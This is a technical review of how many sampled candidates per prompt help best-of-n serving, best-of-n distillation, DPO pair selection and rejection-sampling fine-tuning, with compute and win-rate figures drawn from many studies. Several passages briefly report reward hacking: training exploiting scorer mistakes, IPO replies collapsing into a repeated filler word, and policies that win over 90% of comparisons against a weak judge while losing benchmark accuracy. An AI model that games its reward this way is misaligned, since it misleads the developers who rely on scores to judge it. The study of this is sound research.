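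Recent measurements show the same diminishing returns. *StarOR* (2026) reports best-of-*n* results on OptMATH, where models turn word problems into optimization programs. Its selection method runs the programs and takes the most common result instead of using a reward model. Accuracy rose from 12.45% at *n* = 2 to 20.28% at 8 and 24.90% at 32, an average of about three points per doubling. Tokens per problem rose more than 16-fold, from 8,600 to 141,800. Because the samples ran in parallel, the time per problem rose much less, from 37 to 104 seconds.

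In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), the best of *K* independent agent sessions gains 400 log₁₀ *K* points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess, over a single session. That lead means winning *K* times out of *K* + 1, the same win rate as in the first table. Each doubling of *K* adds about 120 points but raises the win rate by less than the doubling before. Updating the model from feedback while it worked on a task improved results faster than extra sessions at first, but then slowed to about the same rate.

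*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that sampling at serving time adds delay and that its gains usually don't carry over to later queries. When another user asks the same question, the developer has to generate *n* candidates again.

### Training the gain into the policy

Best-of-*n* distillation trains a policy to write, in one attempt, answers like the best of *n* from the original policy. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest version. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-*n* distribution is the solution of the objective behind DPO when β is 1/(*n* − 1) and the reward is essentially ln *F*, where *F* is the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher. β therefore falls from 1 at *n* = 2 to 0.14 at *n* = 8 and 0.016 at *n* = 64, which lets the policy move further from the original but also gives training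 more room to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Because the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, avoiding bad answers matters more than reaching the best ones. Moving an answer from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the top.

BOND combines two losses. One is the ordinary supervised loss on the best-of-*n* answers, which pushes the policy to cover their whole range. The other scores the policy's own answers and concentrates probability on those that best-of-*n* would tend to select. In a news-summarization experiment with *n* = 8, training with the supervised loss alone produced answers at clearly lower score percentiles than training with both losses.

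BOND can also reach a large *n* by repeating best-of-2. If two answers are each the better of two, the better of them is the best of four. Six rounds, if the model learned each one perfectly, would therefore match best-of-64 with 12 candidates per prompt instead of 64. If each round took as much compute as a DPO round, the total would be 144*PT* instead of 272*PT*. For best-of-8, the three rounds needed would take more compute than a single best-of-8 round, 72*PT* instead of 48*PT*. Google DeepMind used a version of BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

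In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) estimate *F* once from a fixed set of reference answers, then train the policy by reinforcement learning. Because *n* is just a number in the loss, raising it requires no more candidates. The estimate still takes many answers per prompt. An estimate based on 250 answers was statistically indistinguishable from one based on 600, though 32 were enough for competitive results at *n* = 10.

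Amini and colleagues tested the method on writing positive movie reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. It came closer to best-of-*n* than DPO and the other trained methods did, but best-of-*n* still did better. In the summarization test, they trained on posts from two relationship forums and mostly found no significant difference in performance on posts from other forums. This matters because users of a deployed model will ask about things the training prompts don't cover.

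### When training pays for itself

Best-of-*n* at serving time uses extra compute on every query, whereas training is done once. Suppose a developer has 60,000 prompts, samples eight candidates for each, scores them with a reward model as large as the policy and trains for one epoch of DPO. Generating and scoring take 32*PT* per prompt and training takes 16*PT*, for a total of 2.88 million *PT* across all prompts.

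Serving best-of-8 takes 32*PT* per query, while a single answer from the trained policy takes 2*PT*. Each query therefore saves 30*PT*, and training has paid for itself after 96,000 queries if it captures the whole gain. For other values of *n*,

$$\text{queries} = \text{prompts} \times \frac{4n+16}{4n-2}$$

This gives 240,000 queries at *n* = 2 and about 64,000 at *n* = 64. As *n* grows, the number of queries approaches the number of training prompts, because generating and scoring candidates takes the same compute for a training prompt as for a user's query. In the next table, *n* = 8 and one assumption changes at a time.

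| Assumption | Queries to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 96,000 |
| Count GPU time, with generation eight times slower per operation | 75,000 |
| Train ten times on the same pairs to find good settings | 312,000 |
| Training captures only 60% of the gain | 288,000 |
| Development takes 100 times the compute of the final run | 9.6 million |

If the trained policy keeps 60% of the gain, one answer from it is about as good as the best of three from the original. The fair comparison is therefore with serving best-of-3, and training saves only 10*PT* per query relative to that. A service with 100,000 queries a day would reach even the last row's break-even point in about three months.

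Sampling at serving time makes more sense for a model that will answer few queries, or for a developer who often changes the scorer, because a new scorer takes effect immediately. It also delays replies, which isn't included in the compute count. Zhu and colleagues note that the system can't start sending a reply until it has compared complete candidates, which ruled out best-of-*n* for their live voice product.

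### How much of the gain training captures

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation, which trains a policy to imitate the best of *n* candidates, makes the policy at most as good as best-of-*n* sampling from the starting policy. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one instead of copying the chosen one.

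Zhu and colleagues tested supervised training and DPO on their support chatbot, using pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Best-of-8 selection had raised predicted retention by 2.39 points. Supervised training on the winning replies alone raised it by 0.64 points, while DPO raised it by 5.66. The retention model estimates effect sizes unreliably, so the ranking of the three methods is more trustworthy than any percentage computed from these numbers.

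Simulated users agreed less often with the policy trained with DPO, although selection had increased agreement and the reward counted agreement as good. IPO, another pairwise method, raised predicted retention by 7.01 points, but its replies collapsed into a repeated filler word. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned what made the selected replies good.

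Generating more candidates helped selection much more than it helped training. With 64 candidates instead of eight, the gain from selection rose from 2.39 to 3.74 points, but the gain from DPO only rose from 5.66 to 5.88. By the compute count above, using 64 candidates would take nearly six times as much compute per prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that eight candidates already gave clearly separated pairs, and that DPO's loss changes little when the gap within a pair widens further.

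On tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning can capture much of the gain from sampling. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved at least once in *n* attempts, before and after GRPO training on such tasks.

| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.24% | 38.57% | 47.43% | 55.43% | 62.68% |
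| After GRPO | 42.55% | 56.10% | 61.38% | 65.74% | 69.39% |

After training, one attempt did better than four from the original model. GRPO achieved 83% of the gain from eight attempts and 54% of the gain from 32. The paper's own method reached 46.60% in one attempt, achieving 97% of the gain from eight. In practice, training is worth more than these percentages suggest, because the figures for several attempts assume a perfect checker. A developer has the answers to the training problems but usually has none to check responses to users' questions against.

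The benefit of training shrinks if the trained model is sampled many times. GRPO's lead over the original model fell from 23 points with one attempt to under 7 with 32 attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports that with enough attempts, the original model overtakes the trained one. Training favors strategies that work on average, so the trained model may stop producing the unusual ones that solve the hardest problems. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) describes a similar loss of variety when developers fine-tune models against a reward model.

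Developers who intend to keep sampling several candidates at serving time can train for that instead. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a method that applies the loss to the answer that best-of-*n* returns, so the policy learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones. Doing this directly for a large *n* would require *n* candidates per training prompt. *What should post-training optimize?* describes a way to sample far fewer and extrapolate from their highest rewards.

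## How many candidates per prompt help DPO?

In DPO, most of the benefit of extra candidates comes from the first five. In Zhu and colleagues' support chatbot, going from eight candidates to 64 barely helped. In the largest experiment on the question, using more than 20 made results worse until the researchers changed which answer they used as the rejected one.

Five candidates per prompt is a common default. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used five, with best–worst pairs, in the paper that introduced SimPO. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the same procedure and cites their result as evidence that five is enough. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used 12 in each of three DPO rounds on Llama 2 models, after finding that the gain from picking among candidates at serving time levelled off at about 20. *BEACON*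 (2025) compares a method that stops sampling early with a baseline that always samples 16.

### From two candidates to 400

Xiao and colleagues tested the default on four models. They first fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, on chat data, and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as released. Each model generated between 5 and 200 answers to every prompt from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They scored the answers with a reward model called ArmoRM, then trained each model for one epoch of DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt.

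None of the four models improved steadily as *n* grew. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also tried two candidates and 400.

| Candidates per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.75% |
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the scores at 5 and 20 are indistinguishable. The later drop is small, but it appears at all three larger sizes. The gain from two candidates to five varied widely between models. It was 13.4 points here, 9.0 for the Mistral instruct model, 5.9 for the fine-tuned Llama and 0.9 for the fine-tuned Mistral.

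### Which answer to reject

Xiao and colleagues then kept 200 candidates per prompt and varied which two they used as the training pair. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They picked the answers closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, and added the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs, and training each of the four starting models on each pair gave 84 policies.

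All 84 did at least as well as the model they started from. The best pair in most cases was μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 48.18%. Pairs with close scores did badly, with μ + 2σ against μ + σ reaching only 34.63%. The same model gave a similar picture with 400 candidates:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
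| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | n/a |

The table supports not using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, which is a weaker conclusion than Xiao and colleagues' claim that rejecting the answer at μ − 2σ is the key to good results. When the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one, rejecting an average answer scores less than a point lower than rejecting the answer at μ − 2σ, a difference well within the noise, while rejecting the lowest-scoring answer scores seven points lower.

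Their practical rule takes the best of all *n* candidates as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. At *n* = 5 this is the usual method, and as *n* grows only the chosen answer improves. They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for μ − 2σ, but it is a poor one if scores are normally distributed. On average, the worst of five lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls below μ − 2σ for just 11% of prompts. The worst of about 27 would average μ − 2σ. The rule probably works because the worst of five is rarely an extreme answer, and any rejected answer scoring between the mean and μ − 2σ seems to work.

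With this rule, all four models improved as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 200, though in some cases the gains shrank along the way. The only decline was a slight one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. When Xiao and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, Skywork, the gains levelled off. Scores on academic tests hardly changed. Between 5 and 200 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.88% to 77.26%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 40.64% to 39.66%.

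In the paper's main comparison, at 400 candidates, the usual method scores 42.0% and the paper's own method scores 49.1%. But the 49.1% matches the run that rejected the answer at μ − 2σ, so it doesn't measure the worst-of-five rule.

### Why the lowest-scoring answer can hurt

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. As *n* rose from 5 to 400, training reached a lower loss, but the win rate didn't improve to match. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln *n*). Once the gap is wide, the logarithm in the DPO loss is nearly flat, so the policy learns little from the pair and fits the peculiarities of outliers.

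The DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, although this argument treats it as if it did. Every pair starts with the same loss, however far apart its scores are. The signal from a pair weakens as the policy separates the two answers. Training weights each pair by σ(−*g*), where σ is the logistic function and *g* is the bracketed term in the loss. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 by the time *g* reaches 3. A pair with a garbled rejected answer could reach that point quickly, because the policy can make garbled text less likely without learning what makes the chosen answer good.

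The size of the gap doesn't explain the results either. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with one at μ − 2σ reached 49.09%, while pairing one at μ + 2σ with the lowest-scoring answer reached 39.35%, yet the two gaps are equal if scores are symmetric around the mean. Something about the lowest-scoring answers seems to lower the results. One possible explanation is that the worst of several hundred answers is often cut off, repetitive or off topic. Reading a few dozen of them would be an easy way to check.

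Experiments on tasks with checkable answers make this more plausible. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models to write code, pairing correct chosen answers with various kinds of rejected ones. Rejecting gibberish of the same length helped little more than further training on the chosen answers. Rejecting incorrect programs helped more, even when the researchers attached them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens.

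The training settings may also be partly responsible. Xiao and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for all the pairs from a given starting model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that replacing one preference dataset with another reversed which learning rate worked better. That was a single swap within one model family, but it means a rule for choosing pairs can look bad merely because the settings suit a different rule. Retuning for the highest-against-lowest pairs might recover some of the lost performance.

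### What theory says about the pair

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training. They assume that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

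DPO makes an answer more likely if it appears more often among the chosen answers than the rejected ones, and a small β greatly magnifies the difference.

Suppose the chosen answer is the best of *n* from the reference model and the rejected one is a separate, ordinary answer. The ratio is then *nF*^(*n*−1), where *F* is again the share of answers that score lower. Raising it to the power 1/β gives the best-of-*m* distribution with

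$$m = 1 + \frac{n-1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, five candidates per prompt would produce a policy as good as best-of-41, and 20 candidates would match best-of-191. With β lowered to 0.02, five candidates would match best-of-201. In this ideal case, lowering β has the same effect as adding candidates, without using more compute. Real training falls far short of this because the data is finite, the scorer makes mistakes and the policy has to generalize from a few answers per prompt. The ideal case still shows why the number of candidates need not limit how good a policy DPO can produce.

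Pan and colleagues also argue from the formula that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Changing the rejected distribution has little effect if it affects only answers that π_w rarely produces. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model ranked five answers drawn from several sources. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best answer always chosen, changing the rejected one from worst to second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. These figures are averages over three runs.

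The widest pair performed best in this test but not in Xiao and colleagues' runs with large *n*. The two results are compatible because the worst of five is seldom as extreme as the worst of 200. Pan and colleagues add that sampling more candidates helps mainly by improving the chosen answer, which is the only part of the pair that changes with *n* under the worst-of-five rule.

They also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. This result holds only if the model can adjust each answer's probability separately, in which case it is a strong reason to sample widely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result, but they also show that after one update on a single pair in a real language model, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became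 more likely.

Kim and colleagues then studied a toy model in which an answer is a single number and the reward falls with its squared distance from a target. They compared pairs of two random answers with pairs in which the first answer is the best of *K*. When the policy is three standard deviations from the target, best-of-*K* pairs with a large *K* give the loss about five times as much curvature as random pairs, which makes it easier to optimize. When the policy is already close, they give at most three-quarters as much. By this account, best-of-*K* sampling helps a poor policy most and can slow the training of a good one. In a smaller test on a real 8-billion-parameter model, they replaced the chosen answers in an existing dataset with the model's own best samples. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data, and a second round raised this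 to 58.6%.

### Checkable tasks and newer models

In mathematics, a larger *n* can help in a different way, by producing correct answers to more problems. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve problems by writing Python code and reading its output over several turns. They ran three rounds of a DPO variant that leaves the program's output out of the loss. Each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one, so more candidates didn't make the pairs more extreme.

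| Candidates per prompt | Prompts covered in round one | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | n/a | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| 6 | 60% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Going from 6 to 12 candidates per prompt helped on both tests, while going from 12 to 30 made almost no difference. With 30 candidates, the model found a correct solution for about 50% more prompts than with 6, so some of the gain may come from having more training pairs.

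The source of the candidates also mattered. In the runs above, part of each pool came from the previous round's model to add variety. When all 30 candidates came from the current model, the scores fell to 83.1% and 49.5%, and the MATH score was hardly better than with a mixed pool of six.

With preference data, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) found no trend in win rate between one candidate per prompt and seven. It trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Direct Nash Optimization, a relative of DPO that works from pairwise preferences instead of a reward, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.90% and 45.96%, although the number of pairs grew from 6,733 with one candidate to 68,819 with seven. The pool also included reference answers from a teacher model, and the chosen answers averaged 5.8 to 5.9 on a scale with a maximum of 6.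 Extra candidates therefore had almost no room to improve the chosen answers, at least by the judge's scores.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that read images, reports its best overall performance with the widest score gaps. This result, like Pan and colleagues', suggests that a wide gap isn't harmful in itself.

Developers can also get rejected answers from a source other than the policy. Cai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on code, and accuracy rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when they replaced wrong answers from a model of the same size with wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller model needs about a fourteenth of the compute per token. Wrong answers with low probability under the policy also worked better than those with high probability.

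Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, seem to find the opposite in mathematics. They trained a separate model to write convincing but wrong solutions, and rejecting these worked better than rejecting ordinary wrong answers. How convincing a rejected answer should be remains unresolved. In both experiments, though, the most useful rejected answers were real attempts at the task by another model, so getting them doesn't require a larger *n*.

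There is little evidence on safety. The LLM-jp team's judge graded answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5, and ties at the top of such a short scale limit the benefit of sampling more candidates.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested pair selection on harmlessness and other data, with newer models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

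With a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Selection did protect the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from such a drop. With a safety reward model as the judge, training on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.55 points on average, though the results varied widely between runs, while training on selected pairs didn't lower it. Oh and colleagues held the number of candidates fixed, so their results don't show whether a larger *n* makes a model safer. The other experiments here don't show this either, and none of them tests hundreds of candidates on long reasoning answers.

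### The gain per GPU-hour

The hypothetical DPO round described earlier, with 60,000 prompts and 500-token answers, takes 18 GPU-hours at *n* = 5 and 609 at *n* = 200. The next table combines those GPU-hours with Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Step in *n* | Rejected answer | Change in win rate, points | Extra GPU-hours | Points per 100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Lowest score | +13.4 | 9 | +147 |
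| 5 to 20 | Lowest score | +1.7 | 45 | +3.6 |
| 5 to 200 | Lowest score | −2.1 | 591 | −0.4 |
| 5 to 200 | Lowest of 5, then μ − 2σ | +2.9 | 591 | +0.5 |
| 5 to 400 | Lowest of 5, then μ − 2σ | +3.9 | 1,198 | +0.3 |

Even with a well-chosen rejected answer, raising the number of candidates per prompt (*n*) from 5 to 200 adds about half a point per doubling. The gain per GPU-hour is about 300 times smaller than when raising *n* from 2 to 5. These estimates come from one model with one score per setting, and the gain from 2 to 5 was much smaller for the fine-tuned Mistral.

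A developer who wants to improve the chosen answers probably doesn't need hundreds of candidates. The highest score in the 400-candidate runs, 50.71%, came from choosing the answer at μ + 2σ, which the best of about 27 candidates reaches on average. Sampling 27 would take 85 GPU-hours instead of 1,216. None of these studies tested that exact setting, so trying it before sampling more is sensible.

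The gain from increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 200 is also no larger than the difference between two labs' results for the usual method, DPO with five candidates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng, Xia and Chen reported 48.2% with this method, while Xiao and colleagues reported 45.2%. Meng, Xia and Chen also reported 53.7% using SimPO with five candidates, which is higher than any score Xiao and colleagues reached with 400.

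## How many candidates, and from which model, help rejection-sampling fine-tuning?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves rejected answers out of its loss, so extra candidates help only if they give the policy better or more varied answers to imitate. On mathematics problems, sampling up to 100 candidates per prompt keeps producing new solutions, but at a decreasing rate. For the same compute, sampling many answers from a small model often produces better training data than sampling a few from a large one.

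### What developers have disclosed

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat versions of that model. In each round, the latest model generated new candidate answers and a reward model scored them. As the number of answers per prompt increased to 100, the highest reward kept rising while the median stayed flat. Touvron and colleagues interpret the gap between the two as the potential gain from training on the best answer. They didn't compare models trained with different numbers of samples, so the actual gain is unknown.

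The best sampling temperature changed during training. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values above 1 make unlikely words more likely to be chosen. After preference training, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. A developer who keeps the old temperature therefore gets a lower top reward from the same number of candidates.

Meta generated candidates only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on its answers. Having each of the four sizes (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion) generate its own candidates would have taken 77% more compute for generation. Touvron and colleagues left open how much the smaller models gained from the larger one's answers. They also found that training the third version only on the second version's samples made it worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best samples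 from all earlier versions fixed this.

Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt for Llama 3 in 2024. It used PagedAttention, which divides the key-value cache into small blocks and assigns them as each answer grows. All the answers to a prompt can share the blocks that hold the prompt. This more than doubled throughput, so 20 answers took no more GPU time than 10 had before. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from 10 to 20 answers raises the expected best score by about 0.33 standard deviations.

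Later disclosures mostly concern tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled "multiple" answers per prompt for its reasoning model, without giving a number, and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 others. The sampled answers came from a version of the model near the end of a long reinforcement-learning run. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed the same recipe.

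Some developers instead generate candidates with a model other than the one they train. *Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3 to attempt tasks that require many steps of computer work and kept only the attempts that passed every unit test. It then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the remaining 40,820 for five epochs.

### Correct answers repeat

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, counted how many different solutions extra sampling finds. They fine-tuned Llama models on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, then sampled up to 100 more solutions per question from each model. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one of the rest for each distinct list of equations.

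| Samples per question | Distinct solutions, 7-billion model | Distinct solutions, 33-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

The counts for a single sample are above 1, so they evidently include the human-written solution. With 100 samples, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 53 correct solutions per question, but only about one in ten was distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model wrote 89 correct solutions but even fewer distinct ones, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training questions.

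Training on the distinct solutions from 100 samples per question raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, while the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, going from 54.6% to 54.5%. Three samples per question gave a gain of about two points. Keeping duplicates gave similar accuracy but took much more training time. Since training takes 6*PT* per answer, removing duplicates can save more compute than cutting the number of samples.

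Sampling from several models produced more varied solutions. Yuan and colleagues combined 100 samples per question from each of four models, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. The combined pool had 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and fine-tuning on these solutions raised the 7-billion model's accuracy to 49.3%. Generating the 400 samples per question takes only about a fifth more compute than generating 100 from the 33-billion model. Adding the 33-billion model's samples to the pool raised the number of distinct solutions per question only to 13.65.

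### Easy prompts supply most of the data

If every prompt gets the same number of candidates, easy prompts produce most of the correct answers. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used dataset of synthetic solutions to the MATH training problems. The hardest problems were the largest difficulty group but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of these problems had no correct solution in the dataset.

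*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) shows the same skew in a recommendation task, where the model must put the right item at the top of a list. Eight samples per prompt gave a usable answer for only 32% of the 6,000 prompts. Lists of ten items made up 10% of the prompts but 19% of the training data for the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. No version of that model beat its starting point on development data.

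Tong and colleagues tested whether correcting the skew helps. They built datasets of about 590,000 solutions in which hard problems had as many correct solutions as easy ones, or more. Compared with ordinary rejection sampling at the same dataset size, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.1 to 4.5 points for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but by only about one point for DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-3-70B. Tong and colleagues suspect that these stronger models had little left to learn from the same problems, however many solutions they were trained on.

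Hard problems need many attempts. The project sampled about 150 million solutions, which took 160 days on one A100 GPU. About 5 million solutions would have given 90% of the problems their full quota in the evenly balanced dataset. Guaranteeing just one correct solution for each hard problem took less sampling but barely helped.

Developers can also limit how much easy prompts contribute. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, kept at most two successful attempts per question. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 31.7% of its attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%, so without a limit many questions would have supplied more than two. The limit balances the dataset, but generating the discarded attempts still uses compute.

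### What correct answers cannot teach

Even distinct solutions stop helping if the set of problems doesn't grow. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model write solutions to a fixed set of 8,000 or 16,000 problems. As they increased the number of correct solutions in training from 10,000 to 50,000, test error stopped falling, and on GSM8K it eventually rose.

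Setlur and colleagues blame the filter, which checks only the final answer. A solution can contain a wrong or irrelevant step and still end correctly, and supervised training teaches the policy to copy that step. To test this, they inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the right answer. The model trained on these did worse than the model that had generated the solutions. Sampling more candidates adds to the problem because it collects more of these flawed solutions along with the good ones.

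A model can learn which steps to avoid from incorrect solutions. For each wrong solution, Setlur and colleagues sampled several continuations from every step to find where the model could no longer recover. They then used DPO to make the solution up to that point less likely. The gain matched that from eight times as much synthetic data. The method needs fewer problems and solutions, but sampling the extra continuations takes a lot of generation compute.

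In these experiments, simply pairing whole correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on the supervised model. Such pairs did help in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so the failure may depend on the data or the settings.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses errors without DPO. Its training examples show one or more wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect, and then a correct solution. The examples are longer for problems on which the generator made frequent and varied mistakes. The method outperformed ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics, especially on hard problems.

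Results on newer reasoning data are more favorable to repeated sampling. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for training smaller models in mathematics, code and science. Sampling several answers per question let them enlarge a data source at least 16-fold, and the larger datasets brought significant gains. The sampled answers contain long chains of reasoning, which probably vary more than short GSM8K solutions.

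Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, but none improved performance significantly. With a strong generator, compute may therefore be better used to generate more answers than to check them.

### Best-of-five on open-ended prompts

For preference data, the direct evidence suggests a small benefit from choosing the best candidate. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2-9b-it write five answers to each instruction, scored the answers with ArmoRM, and trained two small models on different selections of those answers. The scores below are the average of the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

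| Answer used for training | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| One random sample | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Worst of five | 12.0 | 15.1 |

The gains from best-of-five, 0.2 and 0.7 points, are too small to distinguish from chance on benchmarks of this size. Training on the worst answer lowered the scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If that drop is real, a filter that takes little compute and removes bad answers could provide much of the benefit of a larger *n*.

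The choice of generator mattered far more. On another set of instructions, the Minitron model scored 13.2 when trained on answers from Gemma-2-27b-it, 14.9 with answers from the smaller Gemma-2-9b-it and 16.2 with answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues found several other cases in which training on a model's answers worked better than training on those of a larger model in the same family. They attribute this to compatibility, meaning that a small model learns less from answers to which it assigns very low probability.

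### A small generator against a large one

A fair comparison of generators has to hold compute constant. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, do this for tasks with checkable answers. If both models write answers of the same length, generation compute is proportional to model size, so the same budget buys

$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}} \, S_{\text{large}}$$

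where *S* is the number of samples per prompt and *P* the number of parameters. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 can therefore write 30 solutions for every 10 from the 27-billion version.

More attempts can make up for a lower success rate. If the large model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, ten attempts produce at least one correct solution 89% of the time. The small model reaches the same 89% with 30 attempts if its success rate is 7%.

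The next table gives the small generator's relative lead on MATH. The last three rows compare the accuracy of models trained for the same number of steps on each generator's correct solutions.

| Measure | 3 samples against 1 | 30 samples against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct solution | +11% | +6% |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | +86% | +125% |
| Accuracy after training Gemma 7B | +6.0% | +5.8% |
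| Accuracy after training Gemma 2 9B | +3.8% | +2.0% |
| Accuracy after training Gemma 2 27B | +5.8% | +4.3% |

The small model's data also had a 7% higher share of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. But the models trained on this data made such errors no more often than those trained on the large model's solutions.

Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. But when Bansal and colleagues took one sample per problem from each generator, the large model's data was better. They suggest that earlier work favored large generators because it compared equal numbers of samples. The results on code were mixed.

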